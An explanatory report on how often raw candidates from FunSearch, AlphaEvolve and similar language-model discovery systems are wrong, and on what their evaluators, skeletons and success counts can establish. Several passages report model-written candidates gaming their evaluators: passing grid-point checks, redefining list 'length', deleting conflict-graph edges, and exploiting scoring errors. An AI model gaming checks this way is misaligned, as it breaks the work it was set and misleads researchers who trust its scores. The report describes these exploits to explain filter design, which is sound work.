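# Error rates among the raw candidates of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar discovery systems

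## How generate-and-filter discovery works and what counts as a wrong candidate

Generate-and-filter discovery uses a language model to search for new results in mathematics and computer science. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. The model proposes many answers to a problem, a check rejects most of them, and people look only at the few that survive. Google DeepMind announced the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote in *FunSearch* that the system's automatic check "guards against hallucinations and incorrect ideas". A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model produces without basis in fact. Later systems apply the same method to whole files of code and to mathematical proofs.

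In this report, a candidate is one program, construction or proof as the model wrote it, before any check. A filter is any check that determines which candidates the system keeps.

### The loop

The method needs problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Many problems lack this property. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but testing it would take years.

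In the cap set problem, which the FunSearch team worked on, checking a candidate is far easier than finding a good one. The problem concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added position by position, wrapping round at 3 so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these strings in which no three different members add up to all zeros. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but adding 22 to the collection spoils it, because 00 + 11 + 22 = 00. The goal is to find the largest cap set for each n. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of 500 strings, because there are only about 21 million triples to test at most. Finding a large set is much harder. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put the search space for n = 8 at around 3^1600, a number with more than 700 digits.

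A person has to set the search up. For AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things that the user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (often a naive one), and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. After that the cycle runs by itself:

1. The software picks a few of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt, the text that the model receives. FunSearch uses two, in order of score, followed by the opening line of a third that does not exist yet.
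2. The model writes the missing program. This is the candidate.
3. An evaluator runs the candidate within fixed time and memory limits, checks the output and returns a score or a rejection.
4. The software stores each candidate that passes, together with its score, and builds the next prompt from the enlarged store.

*AgentDiscover* (2026) calls the model in this loop the "proposer", the store the "archive", and the rule that picks past candidates for the next prompt the "search algorithm". In most systems that rule is fixed code, but in *AgentDiscover* a language model with access to tools both directs the search and writes the candidates.

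Proof-writing systems follow the same outline more loosely. The candidate is an argument in prose or in a formal language, there is often no score to improve, and the filter cannot be a program that runs the candidate and measures the result.

### What each kind of filter can establish

An evaluator checks an output only against the constraints someone coded and scores it only on the inputs someone chose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes both limits in work with AlphaEvolve. If a problem requires a function to stay positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at a grid of points, a function that dips below zero between those points can pass. The paper calls such exploits a "cheating phenomenon". When the team wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, the evaluator could try only a finite number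 of them, so the general claim needed a separate proof. In a cruder exploit, which a mathematician described to Bäuerle and colleagues, a candidate defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

A wrong candidate that the filter accepts is a false pass. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore treats a pass as strong evidence only where the evaluator is reliable, and adds that the approach is limited to fields that have evaluators.

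A language-model checker reads a candidate and judges whether it is correct. It can assess an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which an evaluator cannot run, but its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test on 21 proofs in which the standard checkers repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones on pedantic grounds. The failures were consistent over three trials, which suggests that repeating the same check would not have removed them.

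Lean is a proof assistant, software that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms. A pass establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means what its author intended, a limit that Lean's own reference manual notes. Even establishing that the statement follows takes some care. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have finished a proof, includes checking that the build process compiles the file containing the main theorem and that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, excludes proofs that depend on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceptance by a proof assistant also leaves open whether a result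 is new or matters.

Human referees have to answer those questions. *Accepted proofs* (2023) reports that referees usually start by asking whether a claim is true, new and interesting enough to publish. No automatic filter covers all three. But refereeing is slow and cannot guarantee that a proof is correct. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of Kempe's claimed proof of the four-colour theorem (any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ), which stood for more than a decade before Heawood refuted it.

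### Six senses of "wrong"

The simplest failure is a program that does not finish running because it has a syntax error, crashes or exceeds its limits. Another program may finish but return something that breaks a constraint, such as a "cap set" containing 00, 11 and 22. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call both kinds "incorrect", and FunSearch discards them before they reach the store. Both are errors in the ordinary sense, though a program that needs eleven minutes under a ten-minute limit might have returned a good answer. Some failures do not come from the model's code. Bäuerle and colleagues note that an AlphaEvolve experiment can fail because another job has taken over the machines.

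How often candidates break a constraint depends heavily on the skeleton, the fixed, human-written code around the part the model may change. In FunSearch's cap set search, the skeleton goes through all the strings in order of priority and adds each one only if it forms no forbidden triple with the strings already in the set. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities. Any order yields a cap set, so a candidate can crash or produce a small set but can hardly produce an invalid one. Without the skeleton, the same model working on the same problem could produce invalid sets much more easily. Two published failure rates may therefore differ because of the skeletons rather than the models.

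Most of the candidates that a mature search discards are probably valid but no better than what people already had. The four-string cap set above, for example, is correct but useless. "No better" also needs a baseline, because a candidate can improve on its parent program (the one the model was revising) and still fall far short of the best published result. It would be odd to call such a candidate an error, yet filters reject many of them. FunSearch even deletes programs that have passed every check. It keeps programs in separate populations and periodically empties the worse half of these populations to make room for copies of better programs. The discard rate, the share of candidates that a filter rejects, equals the error rate only if the filter rejects every wrong candidate and no others.

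A candidate can also be correct but already known. In *On different reliability standards in current mathematical research*, Skopenkov (2021) defines a paper's reliability as the validity and novelty of its results, so a rediscovery fails this standard even if its mathematics is right. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave a proof-writing agent called Aletheia a list of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They distinguish problems where the agent found an existing solution in the literature from problems where it seems to have independently worked out a solution that was already published.

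The same team separates "technically correct" answers from "meaningfully correct" ones. The difference is a misread problem. "Convolution", for instance, names more than one way of combining two functions, and a flawless proof about the additive kind does not settle a question about the Dirichlet kind. *Formal Conjectures* sorts such mismatches by where they start:

- Translation: the original statement was accurate and explicit, and the formal version gets it wrong.
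- Underspecified: the original was accurate but left out details that its readers would have filled in.
- Source: the original statement does not express what its author intended.

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 mismatches so far. Whether a misreading counts against the model depends on where the error arose. If Erdős's own wording was faulty, as Feng and colleagues found in one case, a model that answered the problem exactly as written made no mistake.

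The remaining kind of wrong candidate is a false claim presented as true, which is an error in the fullest sense and often the hardest to see. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong intermediate assertion can make a whole argument fail even though every later step is valid on its own terms and nothing on the surface reveals the error. In one problem from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models grade proofs, the task was to prove a false statement in algebra. Some models reached the result by wrongly asserting that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a system in which every ideal (a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system) has a single generator. The ideal that x and y generate together has no single generator. Human graders gave these answers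 zero, while nearly every language-model grader gave them 0.9 out of 1.

Program search is less exposed to this last failure because the evaluator, not the model, scores each program. The risk rises again when someone claims more for a program than the evaluator tested.

### Per candidate, per run, per problem

An error rate also needs a denominator, which is commonly the number of candidates, runs or problems. A run is one complete search and may generate thousands or millions of candidates.

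An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a team works on five problems, makes four runs on each and generates 50 candidates per run, for 1,000 in all.

| Stage (invented figures) | Candidates left | Share rejected so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | – |
| Runs to the end within its limits | 700 | 30% |
| Meets every constraint, according to the evaluator | 450 | 55% |
| Scores better than its parent program | 60 | 94% |
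| Beats the best result the team knows of | 4 | 99.6% |
| Right and new, according to experts | 2 | 99.8% |

Of the four candidates that reach the experts, one exploits a rounding error in the evaluator and one repeats a construction from an old paper. The other two belong to different problems.

The error rate in this table depends on what counts as an error. The model wrote broken code for 30% of the candidates. In total, 55.1% of the candidates are wrong: the 300 that did not finish, the 250 with a detected constraint violation and the one with an undetected violation. Counting all wasted effort raises the rate to 99.8%. The failure rate is 90% per run, since 18 of the 20 runs produced nothing new, and 60% per problem. The experts saw four candidates and found one false, an error rate of 25%. The filter's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right, is therefore 75%.

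The per-problem figure is especially easy to improve, because the team can run the search for longer. If each candidate had an independent chance p of being a new result, the chance of at least one success in n candidates would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.002, as in the invented funnel, 200 candidates per problem give a 33% chance and 1,000 candidates give 86%, even though the model is no better. The formula is only a rough guide, because the model builds each real candidate from earlier survivors, so the candidates are not independent.

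Runs are also hard to use as a unit for counting failures. The 11 mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied started more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months and rarely ran only one per problem. Many started an exploratory run, watched its progress and then restarted a modified version. A run that someone stops on the first afternoon because the evaluator has a loophole fails differently from one that searches for a week and finds nothing.

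The number of attempts behind each candidate also varies. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, AlphaEvolve's model writes a program that searches for constructions within a time budget of, say, 100 seconds, rather than writing a construction or a program that prints one. A single search program can try millions of constructions before it reports its best, but the usual count treats it as one candidate. If each of the 700 working programs in the invented funnel had tried a million constructions, the same two discoveries would have come out of 700 million attempts.

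## FunSearch: millions of generated programs for a few new results

To find cap sets, FunSearch had a language model write short functions that rank strings of digits, and fixed code turned each ranking into a set. This division determines most of what could go wrong with a candidate, so it affects how to interpret the numbers.

### From specification to stored program

A search starts from a short Python file called a specification. In the cap set specification that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published, one function builds a set, another scores the finished set by its size, and a third, the priority function, takes a string and returns a number. The search may change only the priority function, which initially returns 0 for every string.

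FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The team did not train it further on the problems. They chose a fast model over a slower one with better output, and reported using on the order of a million samples to get their results.

Each prompt contains two parent programs and an unfinished function, which a comment under its opening line describes as an improved version of the better parent. Two parents worked better than one, and the team saw diminishing returns beyond two. FunSearch draws four completions from each prompt at a sampling temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is.)

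An evaluator then runs the new function inside the fixed code on one or more inputs, such as several values of n, and combines the scores into one number. The time and memory limits depend on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues allowed 30 seconds and 2 GB for cap sets, but 300 seconds and 5 GB for the packing problem described below.

Programs that pass go into one of ten separate populations, which the team calls islands. A new program joins the island that its parents came from. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and it picks group i, with score s_i, with probability

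p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

The sampling temperature T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains programs, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. At T = 0.1, a group that scores one point higher than another is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. If the score is the size of the set, almost every prompt builds on the best few groups. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

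Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. The team compares the islands to small experiments running side by side, where a copy of a more promising experiment replaces one that is stuck near a mediocre answer.

### Why any working priority function gives a true cap set

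The fixed code skips any string that would complete a forbidden triple, so any ranking, even a random one, produces a valid cap set.

For n = 2, this takes a minute to check by hand. The starting function gives all nine strings the same priority, and the code in the main paper tries them in descending order, starting with 22.

| String | Check against the set so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | The set is empty | Added |
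| 21 | Only one other string | Added |
| 20 | 22 + 21 + 20 = 00 | Skipped |
| 12 | No forbidden triple | Added |
| 11 | No forbidden triple | Added |
| 10 | 12 + 11 + 10 = 00 | Skipped |
| 02 | 22 + 12 + 02 = 00 | Skipped |
| 01 | 21 + 11 + 01 = 00 | Skipped |
| 00 | 22 + 11 + 00 = 00 | Skipped |

The result is 22, 21, 12 and 11. Four is the maximum for n = 2, so a function that does no ranking solves this case.

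In higher dimensions the same function still gives a valid set, but no longer a good one. The code keeps exactly the strings that contain no 0. Three digits chosen from 1 and 2 add up to 0 (wrapping at 3) only if they are all equal, so three different strings without a 0 never form a forbidden triple. Any string with a 0 is left out because it completes a triple with two strings from earlier in the list, one with every 0 replaced by 1 and the other with every 0 replaced by 2. The set therefore has 2^n members. For n = 8, the search starts from a correct program that gives a set of 256, half the size of FunSearch's best set of 512. The previous record was 496.

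The supplement contains a second version of the code, which tries tied strings from 00 upwards and ends up with 00, 01, 10 and 11. It also omits a check in the main paper's version, which tests the finished set again and returns no score if the test fails. The supplement's version only counts the members. The extra test should never fail as long as the priority function does nothing but return numbers.

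In slides from June 2026, Omar Fawzi, one of the paper's authors, lists this guarantee as a reason for the skeleton, along with the fact that the model doesn't have to write the routine code. Bin packing is similarly protected, because the fixed code passes the evolving function only bins that still have room for the item. The later *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) fixes both the solver and the validity check and lets the model change only the priority function. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) reimplemented FunSearch for working mathematicians. They expect it to be most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the model's part may be imprecise because the surrounding code is rigorous.

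The guarantee fails if a candidate can change the fixed code's data. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) adapted FunSearch to look for large sets of bit strings that remain distinguishable after some bits go missing. The fixed code gave the priority function a graph with an edge between any two strings that cannot both be in the set. Some model-written functions deleted edges, which made conflicting strings look compatible and the sets look larger. Weindel and Heckel stopped this by passing the graph in a form that the function could not change. The cap set code in FunSearch's supplement passes each string as a Python tuple, which a function cannot change either.

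### What the evaluator rejected, and how often

In the cap set search, a candidate is wrong if it crashes, exceeds a time or memory limit, or returns something other than a number. Nearly all the others are valid, but most of those are mediocre.

The pseudocode in the supplement shows that the evaluator rejects some programs that work and keeps some that partly fail. It gives no score to a function that calls one of the earlier versions from its prompt, even if the function runs without trouble. It also stores any program that earns a score on at least one input, so a function that works for n = 7 and crashes for n = 8 can stay in the population and become a parent.

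Romera-Paredes and colleagues do not report what share of programs the evaluator discarded, either in the Methods section or in the supplement. Their progress charts count generated programs without separating those that ran from those that failed. They released the search code and the functions of interest, but not a log of rejected programs from which others could calculate the share. Some later groups have been more open. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (2026) comes with a deposit of every candidate from every reported run, and *EliteTable* (2026) reports 41 discards in 30,000 candidate slots, after attempts at repair.

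Roughly 12% of the programs in an admissible-set search (explained below), at most, could have timed out. The team estimates that repeating the search with two million programs would take 160 evaluators two days, which is 27.6 million seconds of evaluator time, or about 14 seconds per program. The time limit for this problem was 120 seconds, so at most 230,000 of the two million programs could have run until the limit. The inputs are round planning figures, and the true share may be far lower. The calculation puts no limit on crashes, which use hardly any time.

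The FunSearch paper describes the model as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". This suggests that broken syntax was not the main obstacle, but the paper gives no rate of syntax errors. Ellenberg and colleagues found that all the models in their reimplementation sometimes returned invalid Python, but they also give no rate.

Any such rate would also depend on settings such as temperature. *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025) describes using FunSearch with a different model to speed up a calculation in particle physics. Temperatures above 1.2 led to functions that did not work, and temperatures below 0.9 led to excessive repetition. FunSearch's own setting was 1.0. Lower temperatures might have reduced the number of broken programs without improving the search, because a model that repeats itself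 finds little that is new.

### How many runs succeeded

The published success figures are per run. They cover cap sets, admissible sets and rules for bin packing.

An admissible set is a set of strings used to combine small cap sets into larger ones. Each string has n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and exactly w of them are nonzero. No two strings may have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions. For any three strings, there must also be a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. The strings 002, 020 and 200 form a small example with n = 3 and w = 1. An admissible set can have at most one string for each way of choosing w positions out of n. A set that reaches this maximum is full-size and is usually called I(n,w). I(12,7) has 792 members and I(15,10) has 3,003.

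Mathematicians want large admissible sets because these give lower bounds on the capacity, a number that describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with n. (If the largest cap set in dimension n has c_n members, the capacity is the least upper bound of c_n^(1/n) over all n.)

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without information about later items. The standard rules for keeping the number of bins low are first fit, which takes the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which takes the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit.

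| Search | What counts as success | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set, n = 8 | 512 strings | 4 of 140 |
| Admissible set, n = 12, w = 7 | Full-size I(12,7) | 3 of 5 |
| Symmetric admissible set, n = 15, w = 10 | Full-size I(15,10) | 2 of 5 |
| All admissible-set runs, including n = 24, w = 17 | Better capacity bound than the previous best | 15 of 15 |
| Online bin packing | Fewer excess bins than first fit and best fit | 10 of 10 |

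On bin packing test problems with 10,000 items, the evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.20% for first fit and 3.90% for best fit. The team trained the rules on problems with 5,000 items and wanted them to work at other sizes, so they also excluded, by hand, functions that explicitly used the number of bins.

In the admissible-set rows, the number of successes depends on the definition of success. The five searches for I(15,10) count as two successes if the set must be full-size and as five if it only has to improve the capacity bound. The paper's best bound, 2.2202 compared with 2.2180 before FunSearch, came from a set that was not full-size. That set, with n = 24 and w = 17, had 237,984 of a possible 346,104 members (69%).

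Most of these samples are small. If each run has a fixed chance of success, 2 in 5 is compatible with a rate from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). The 140 cap set runs give a narrower range of roughly 1% to 7%. Separate runs can reasonably be treated as independent because they start from the same trivial program and share nothing along the way. At a success rate of 4 in 140, it would take 24 runs to have an even chance of finding at least one 512-string set, and 80 runs to have a 90% chance. A person who tried only once would very probably have found nothing new, even though nearly every program that ran had produced a correct cap set.

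The success rate also depended on a human discovery. When the team read the program that had produced I(12,7), they noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to look only for sets with this symmetry. For n = 15 and w = 10, this cut the number of strings to rank from about 3.1 million to at most 16,807. FunSearch had not found I(15,10) with the original skeleton, but it did with the new one, using a model no better than before.

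Ellenberg and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the skeleton when they searched for the largest set of points on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Learned functions that ranked which points to add did better than random rankings. They also tried a skeleton that started with a full grid and removed points in order of priority. They call this formulation mathematically equivalent, but its learned functions did worse on average than random ones.

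### Why two successes in 12.5 million programs is not a success rate

The team's charts for I(15,10) show each run up to about 2.5 million programs. Five runs therefore produced about 12.5 million programs and two successes, or one success per 6.25 million programs. This ratio is useful as an order of magnitude for the effort involved, but it should not be read as the probability that a single sample from Codey produces a full-size set.

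The two successes are counted by run. After a run finds a program that gives the full-size set, later programs in that run may give it too. The paper doesn't report how many did, so the number of full-size programs was at least two and may have been much higher.

The larger problem is that each sample builds on earlier ones. Suppose a record program needs three successive improvements, and each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next one. A search that stores each improvement and continues from it needs about 3,000 samples on average. If the search always returns to the starting program instead, a single sample must make all three improvements at once, which happens once in a billion samples. Dividing successes by samples would therefore give the same model a success rate of 1 in 3,000 in the first search and 1 in 1,000,000,000 in the second.

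The team tested something close to this by removing parts of FunSearch one at a time and searching for I(15,10) again.

| Version | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One parent program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the model always sees the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that outputs the whole ordered list of strings | 0 of 5 |

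Five runs per version are too few to rank the versions by successes alone. If the version without evolution had the same 40% chance of success per run as the full system, it would still fail all five runs about 8% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and full FunSearch did best on that measure. The team describes the skeleton and the evolution of prompts as particularly critical.

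The version without a skeleton does not show how often Codey would have broken the rules if left alone, because the fixed code still went through the model's list and skipped any string that violated a constraint. This version was therefore as safe from invalid sets as the others. Part of the team's case for skeletons is that a model with more code to write has more chances to make mistakes that ruin the whole program, but they did not count such mistakes.

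The FunSearch team also replaced the language model. StarCoder, an openly available model with 15 billion parameters, found no full-size set in five runs, but its sets were still large enough to improve on the previous capacity bound. A version with no language model made random edits, such as inserting a new variable with a randomly chosen operation or deleting an existing one. Although it generated more than 50 million programs, about 20 times as many as one FunSearch run, it levelled off without coming closer than 240 strings to the target of 3,003. The random edits still did better than the team had expected, which the team attributes to the skeleton and the evolutionary search.

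The number of programs can also overstate how much a search has tried. Weindel and Heckel found that the model often repeated itself, so they discard a new function if it gives every string the same priority as one already stored, even if the code looks different. Without this step, they could not find any function that matched the conjectured best code sizes. The published FunSearch pseudocode has no such step, so its millions of programs may include many that do the same thing.

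If samples were independent, one long run would do as well as several short ones with the same total budget. Ellenberg and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare eight short runs with two long runs, each of which had about six times the short runs' combined budget. On cap sets for n = 8, the best short run reached 379 strings, while the long runs, which had different island settings, reached 370 and 349. On a problem about patterns of prime numbers, the best short run reached 582 and the long runs reached 561 and 498. On the isosceles problem, the best short and long runs both reached 90. These results are only suggestive, because there were just two long runs per problem. One possible explanation from Ellenberg and colleagues is that the earlier programs in the prompt influence the model too strongly, so a run that starts badly does not recover.

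None of their 56 short cap set runs, across seven models, got past 448 strings, though some of the models may have seen the published 512-string program during training. But each run had a small budget and cost between 50 cents and 20 dollars, so this is not a failed replication.

The original experiments were not very expensive either. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a search with two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines, or less than a tenth of a cent per program, and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Two of five runs found a full-size I(15,10), so each success would cost $2,000 to $3,500 on average, though the price is for StarCoder and the successes came from Codey. At these prices, a search can discard most of its candidates and still be affordable. Weindel and Heckel tested having the model reason for longer before writing each function.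 On their problem, the same computing budget gave better results when it was spent on more functions with less reasoning for each.

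## AlphaEvolve: results counted per problem rather than per candidate

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, generates far fewer candidates and uses much more compute on each. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, that FunSearch needed millions of language-model samples and AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported how many FunSearch runs reached each result, but the two main AlphaEvolve papers mostly report the number of problems on which the system matched or beat the best known result. That number gives much less information about the candidates.

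### Larger edits and stronger models

FunSearch changed one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve can change with special comments, and the code outside them acts as the skeleton.

The model normally returns a list of edits, each of which quotes a passage from the parent program and supplies a replacement. The quoted passage has to match the parent exactly, so a candidate can fail before any code runs. If the code is short, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

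This freedom also removes some of the protection in FunSearch's cap set search, where the fixed code skipped every string that would have broken the rules. In a typical AlphaEvolve search for large graphs with a certain property, the evaluator calls the evolved code to produce a graph, checks for the property and returns the graph's size as the score. The evolved code can produce a graph without the property, and only the check can catch it.

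In the white paper's experiments, two Gemini models generated the candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Their prompts contained several earlier programs with their scores and, if the user wished, program outputs, equations or whole research papers. A language model could also suggest instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolved these instructions in a separate database.

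### What a rejection means in a cascade of tests

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing time testing a single candidate. At that rate, 3,000 candidates would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one machine. Users can avoid most of this computing time with an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small scale to catch faulty code. The program moves on to each harder test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones.

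The cascade makes a rejection harder to interpret. Suppose a team wants to pack 100 circles into a square as tightly as possible and first tests each candidate on 10 circles, which takes less compute.

| What the candidate does (invented example) | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| Crashes with 10 circles | The program is broken |
| Returns 10 circles that overlap | The output breaks a constraint |
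| Packs 10 circles correctly but loosely | The program is weak at 10 circles, and its result for 100 is unknown |
| Packs 10 circles tightly and 100 loosely | The program is valid but weak at the real task |

A loose packing of 10 circles is not an error. The program that produced it might even be the best candidate for 100 circles, because a method that is inefficient on small cases can do well on large ones. The team could measure how often this happens by running a random sample of rejected programs through the full tests, but the main text of the white paper reports no such check.

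The cutoff also sets a minimum discard rate. If a team lets only the best tenth of candidates through the first test, at least 90% will be discarded, however good the model is. A high discard rate in a cascade may therefore reflect a limited testing budget more than bad code.

AlphaEvolve can reject candidates for other reasons too. A language model can grade properties that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, and users can choose to discard programs that score poorly. Candidates also compete for places in the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes a project to speed up calculations on encrypted data, explains that only correct programs with top ranks return to the database. The ranking can also account for features such as length and complexity to keep the programs varied, so a short program may survive instead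 of a longer one with a better score.

When candidates have several scores, "improvement" is ambiguous. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for several measures often gave better results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well by different standards tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples. A candidate with a lower main score can therefore still help the search.

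Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions" from the language model. How far this holds depends on the task. For Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that ranks machines for incoming computing jobs. The scheduler applies the rule only to machines that can run the job, so a bad rule wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it.

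AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code for attention, the central calculation in most language models. The evaluator compared each modified version with the original on random inputs, but this test can miss faults that appear only on rare inputs. Human experts therefore checked that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. That version ran the attention step 32% faster than the original.

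### The 48-multiplication result

In the white paper's best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The method works for matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to 2×2 blocks and then within each block, gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case.

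Mathematicians can write the rules of matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. A multiplication method corresponds to a way of splitting this tensor into simple pieces, and each piece requires one multiplication. AlphaEvolve started from a standard algorithm that searches for these pieces by repeatedly adjusting numbers to reduce an error. It evolved that algorithm into the program that found the 48 pieces, rather than writing the pieces itself.

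The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program reached and the share of starting points from which it did so. A successful program may therefore have failed from many of its starting points.

Numerical searches usually end with an approximate answer, which would not be a valid method, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number. After rounding, an answer that had been almost right was either exactly right or clearly wrong.

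Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved search program took 15 mutations. This is presumably the number of edits in the line that led to the final program, so it doesn't include other edits the search tried and abandoned.

The claim is also narrow. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's can. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1. Novikov and colleagues count 14 improvements on the best known number of multiplications across all the matrix sizes they tried. For two 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known 23.

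### More than 50 problems in the white paper

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on a selected set of more than 50 mathematical problems, each of which asks for an object with good measurable properties. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so.

Novikov and colleagues think that many of the matched constructions are already the best possible, in which case no system could improve on them. The 20% therefore does not imply an 80% failure rate. Nobody knows how many of the problems had room for a record, so nobody can calculate what share of the possible records AlphaEvolve found.

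The records also vary in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a problem Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

At least one of the listed records depends on the choice of baseline. The white paper lists among its record-breaking constructions an upper bound from Fourier analysis that went from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The later study by Georgiev and colleagues cites a bound of 0.32831 from other mathematicians and one of 0.3102 that has been announced but not published. AlphaEvolve had refined one particular construction, but the result was not the best bound known.

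To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated two of the searches. For matrix multiplication they tested five reduced versions:

- The model always received the initial program instead of evolved ones.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- The instructions in the prompt did not evolve.
- The model could change only one part of the program, the function that measures the error.
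- Only a small language model wrote candidates.

For the touching spheres they tested only the first two. Every reduced version did worse than the full system. The charts show the score, averaged over three runs per setting, rising with the computing budget. A lower average could come from more broken programs, more mediocre ones or slower progress, and the charts do not separate these causes. They also give no count of successful runs like FunSearch's two in five.

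### Search mode and generalizer mode

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a longer study of 67 solved and unsolved problems from the mathematical literature, most of which ask for upper or lower bounds on some quantity. The study expands the white paper's list, so adding the two sets of results would count some problems twice. The team tried to report every problem they had attempted, including some on which they spent very little time, so the study includes failures that a list of successes would omit.

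For most constructions, AlphaEvolve ran in search mode, in which each candidate is a search program with a time limit. The program receives the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to work best early, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to work best later.

A program's score therefore depends on when it is generated. A program that turns a poor packing into a decent one would score well in the first hour but might achieve nothing in the tenth, when it starts from a packing that is already better than any it can produce. A count of improving candidates would include it only in the first case.

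The idea came from the project's first problem, where the team asked the model for a mathematical function directly, so each slow call to the model produced only one construction. To get more from each call, they also tested thousands of simple variations of every function. This restricted the search, and the model eventually produced functions that exploited errors in the scoring. The team later concluded that it would have been better to let the model write the search procedure.

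In generalizer mode, the model must write a program that works for every size of the problem. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes and averages the results. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets in finite grids. Such a grid contains all lists of d numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

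In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

(1/4)p³ + (7/8)p² − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points. It slightly refines a bound that already had the same first two terms.

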